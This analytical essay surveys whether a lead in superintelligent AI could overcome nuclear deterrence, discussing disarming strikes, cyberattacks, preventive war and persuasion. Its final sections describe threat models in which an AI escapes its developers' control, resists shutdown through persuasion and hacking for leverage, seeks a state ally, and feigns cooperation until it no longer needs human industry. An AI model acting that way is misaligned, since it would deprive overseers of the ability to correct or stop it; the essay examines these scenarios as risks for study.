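Nobody has measured precisely how much of the acceleration is due to AI itself. In a July report, METR (2026) cites researchers' own estimates that AI made them about two to four times as productive, but urges great caution about these estimates. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Today's models are far better, but even a researcher who works four times as fast may have to wait just as long for computing power to run each experiment.

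The lead depends on whether the company with the best AI gains more from it than its rivals do. If the company sells its best model, its rivals can use it for their own research, and everyone speeds up together. If it keeps the model for itself, the gap between its growth rate and theirs widens as its lead does, and the lead could then grow faster than diffusion reduces it.

Bostrom gives an example of how self-improvement could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Two projects each take a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Progress is slow for the first nine months. Then the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and the rest takes only three months. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival gets to the fast stage, and has six months to stop the rival from finishing.

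For this to happen, the leader must keep the rival from stealing or copying its work during the fast stage, and the last three months must not depend on slow experiments or new factories. The leader must also stay in control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it. If they did, the AI would hold the lead instead of them.

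## Could a superior learner overcome nuclear-armed states?

Even a lasting lead may not be decisive if a rival has nuclear weapons. A country can be behind in every skill that matters in war and still be able to destroy the leading country's cities. Anyone who wanted to use superior AI to dominate the world would have to take that ability away or find a way around it.

### How a weak state deters a strong one

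A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. States protect this capability mainly by putting missiles on submarines and trucks, which are hard to find. When two rivals both have it, neither can gain by striking first, a situation known as mutual assured destruction.

The political scientist James Fearon explains in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that before nuclear weapons, an invader usually had to defeat a country's army before it could threaten the population. A country's safety therefore depended on the size of its forces, its economy and its alliances. A nuclear power can strike an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States,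 but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and has still been unable to make North Korea give up its weapons.

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. A superior learner might therefore take a strip of land that its rival doesn't value much, but a government fighting for its survival would accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

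### The claim that AI could disarm a nuclear power

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be enough, or even a few months if AI were improving very quickly.

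Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he puts the American-led coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence of what a technological lead can do against an army, not against a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. That was an excellent result against conventional explosives, but if 1% of 300 nuclear missiles got through, they could destroy three cities.

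*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The leap in military capability must be very rapid, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. The new capability must also undermine nuclear deterrence. The paper assumes both conditions, without arguing that either will hold, to show how dangerous a race would then be.

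Pimpale divides the second condition into parts. Deterrence requires leaders who are able and willing to order retaliation, weapons that survive the first strike, and damage that the attacker cares about. An attacker has to defeat only one of these. Nationwide shelters or a very good missile defence would weaken the last, as would a dictator's indifference to his own citizens' lives.

### What learning can do and what has to exist in hardware

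In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming attack feasible, but only if the attacker can keep the victim from launching its missiles before they are hit, find most of its submarines and mobile launchers, and intercept any missiles that survive. Learning would help with all three, but so would equipment that someone has to build and deploy.

| Task | What better learning could add | What the attacker would still need | How the defender could respond |
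|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden forces | Recognising faint signals in vast amounts of data | Satellites and other sensors covering huge areas | Decoys, tunnels and more movement |
| Disabling weapons or communications | Discovering flaws in software | Access to isolated systems, and usually a physical attack before the defender makes repairs | Stricter isolation and spare channels |
| Intercepting missiles | Better guidance and cheaper designs | Thousands of interceptors, with radars and launchers | More missiles, decoys and unpredictable flight paths |

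Pimpale thinks AI would contribute most by making known types of hardware much cheaper and faster to design and produce, which would not require superintelligence. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of hitting its target at 55%. Firing four at each incoming missile would stop it about 96% of the time, if misses are independent. The supply would run out after 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%. Russia has well over a thousand deployed warheads. A better design could make the interceptors more accurate, but the United States would still need factories to make more of them.

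Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare such an attack after gaining a large enough lead in AI, and that only the United States or China could attempt it. The lead would have to last that long, and it would probably have to grow a great deal first, because the best Chinese models have recently been only months behind American ones.

A cyberattack could be much quicker. Pimpale compares routes to domination by what materials they need and how long someone would have to control the AI. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. In tests, AI models have taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls, but nobody was defending it and a set-up error gave them a head start. States also keep much of their nuclear command systems off outside networks. The Stuxnet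 worm still got into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant and damaged about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Fearon points out that disabling a country's nuclear communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

### Why an attacker could not be sure of success

Fearon's strongest objection is that nobody could test the whole plan. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, against an enemy trying to hide and deceive. An AI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions about the enemy that only the attack could test. If the defender has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 90%, but a single mistaken assumption about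 decoys could leave many weapons intact.

Some of the information an attacker needs may not exist yet. Fearon gives the example of a general who flips a coin in private to choose between plans. No AI can learn the choice before the general makes it. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from a large number of sensors is mathematically too hard for any computer. This argument is less persuasive, because many problems that are too hard to solve exactly have useful approximate solutions.

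Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. He thinks that an AI might identify the best possible gamble, as German commanders arguably did against France in 1940, but that it could still fail.

How confident an attacker needs to be depends on how much it has to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Leaving out a fixed cost, it is:

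V = D × (1 − π) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the first strike succeeds, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and V is how much victory must be worth to justify the risk. At a 50% chance of success, victory must be worth as much as the damage. At 90%, it needs to be worth only a ninth as much, and at 99%, about a hundredth. Deterrence would therefore be weak against a leader who was 99% sure of success. Fearon's argument makes it unlikely that anyone could have good grounds for such confidence, but leaders can be overconfident.

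Defenders would also keep adapting. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, partly because it was worried about American missile defences. Pimpale agrees that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation, but thinks a country with much better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. If so, the gap between the two countries' AI matters more than how capable the better AI is. A defender whose AI was nearly as good could probably keep enough weapons safe to retaliate.

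Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that people can settle whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that humans considering this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers this kind of argument by saying that if AI may have any ability the laws of physics allow, nobody can usefully discuss what to do. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it isn't a reason to think a successful disarming attack is likely.

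### Turning victory into control

Winning a war does not guarantee control of the country that lost it. Weisiger points out that the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government on either. AI propaganda might make control harder, because people who suspected that every friendly message came from the occupier's AI could become more determined to resist.

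Robots might solve part of this problem. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator using millions of them to police his own people. A conqueror could also use them in an occupied country, but would have to build them first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of key weapons such as drones, and that robotics has progressed slowly compared with AI software.

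However, a conqueror may not need to govern everyone. By Pimpale's definition, it only needs to stop rivals from developing stronger technology. It could do that by destroying laboratories and chip factories whenever someone rebuilt them, which would take far fewer people than running a country. Weisiger's objection is therefore stronger against world government than against this narrower kind of domination.

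### The temptation to attack first

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that, if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power.

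Katzke and Futerman think that a rival in this position might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping to avoid a full-scale war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They also see a dilemma for the leader, because rivals may keep up if they can steal its research and may attack if they can't.

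*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why such a race could be less stable than a nuclear stand-off. A state with a secure second-strike capability can safely wait, because its weapons will still deter an attack later. In the paper's model, nobody can retaliate against the winner of the AI race, so waiting offers no protection. The model assumes that the winner would dominate completely, which Fearon disputes. But Karl Mueller of RAND argues, in the same volume as Fearon, that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Leaders who wrongly believe Aschenbrenner's claim could therefore start a war.

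Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a preventive attack might not happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme, and few governments would risk nuclear war over computers that seem to be doing nothing harmful. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Mueller adds that China might prefer to follow close behind American companies and let them do the expensive pioneering work.

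Timing also makes such attacks less attractive. Pimpale notes that destroying data centres would interfere mainly with training new models, since existing ones need much less computing power to run. Once a rival had used AI to build new weapons, attacking the AI would be pointless. A preventive attack would therefore have to come early, when evidence of danger was weakest and the attack hardest to justify.

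War could also start by accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that countries which fear losing their nuclear weapons may prepare to launch them at shorter notice and on more ambiguous evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways a country leading in AI could try to reduce these fears, such as costly signals of peaceful intent and rules that require its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Such rules would reassure rivals only if they believed that a later government would keep them.

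### Persuasion, growth and delegation

A superior learner might also gain power without attacking anyone, for example through persuasion. Fearon calls it "fanciful" that an AI could get large majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. Rendall and colleagues take persuasion more seriously, citing a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But making an officer betray his country is much harder than being more persuasive than an expert.

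An AI might need to persuade only a few people with access to the right systems, and in some countries very few people control the nuclear weapons. Fearon admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

AI might also give one country a decisive advantage by speeding up its economic growth. Aschenbrenner thinks advanced AI could raise growth to tens of percent a year. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first will be about ten times larger after a decade. Fearon replies that this would not let the richer country conquer a nuclear-armed one. The American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea can still use its nuclear weapons to deter an invasion.

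The leader's growth could still leave a nuclear power independent but unimportant. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the leader could gain great influence over the others through trade, loans and technology. Pimpale imagines a treaty in which the weaker country gives up its claims to resources in space in return for better trade terms. The concession might seem abstract at the time, but it could exclude that country from most of the wealth of the distant future, even though its weapons would protect it from invasion.

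People could also hand over power gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how companies and governments might rely on AI for more and more decisions because those that didn't would fall behind their competitors. People could lose much of their control over the result even if each step were voluntary and each system did what its users asked. Nuclear deterrence would not prevent this, because nobody attacks. Superior learning would make it more likely, since people tend to give more responsibility to whoever learns a job best. But power could end up divided among many systems from different developers, with none able to dominate the rest.

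Rendall and colleagues note that countries losing ground to their rivals might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, and that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. An AI with influence over those decisions would not need to locate a country's missile submarines to overcome its nuclear deterrent.

### An AI with no territory

Deterrence between states works because each side has cities, people and a government that it does not want to lose. An AI acting for itself would have none of these. It might run in data centres in several countries, including the country it was attacking, and keep spare copies elsewhere. Threatening to bomb the cities of the country that built it would deter it only if it cared about them. The victim might not know whom to blame, and could retaliate against a government that had lost control of the AI.

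Rendall and colleagues describe other ways such an AI could protect itself. It could persuade people not to switch it off, break into important computer systems to gain bargaining power, or offer its services to a government with little to lose. A nuclear-armed ally would add its deterrent to the AI's own advantages. Rendall and colleagues also warn that people and AI might each be tempted to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. People would fear that the AI was about to become too powerful to stop, and the AI would expect them to shut it down before that happened.

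An AI would still have something to lose in a nuclear war, because it would need electricity, working computers and, eventually, new chips, all of which currently depend on people and on factories that the war could destroy. People could threaten to cut off its power or destroy its computers, but the threat would be less credible if hospitals, banks and armies relied on the same machines. The AI would also have trouble secretly building the satellites and interceptors for a disarming attack. Until it could manage without human industry, it would have a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war and a reason to appear cooperative.
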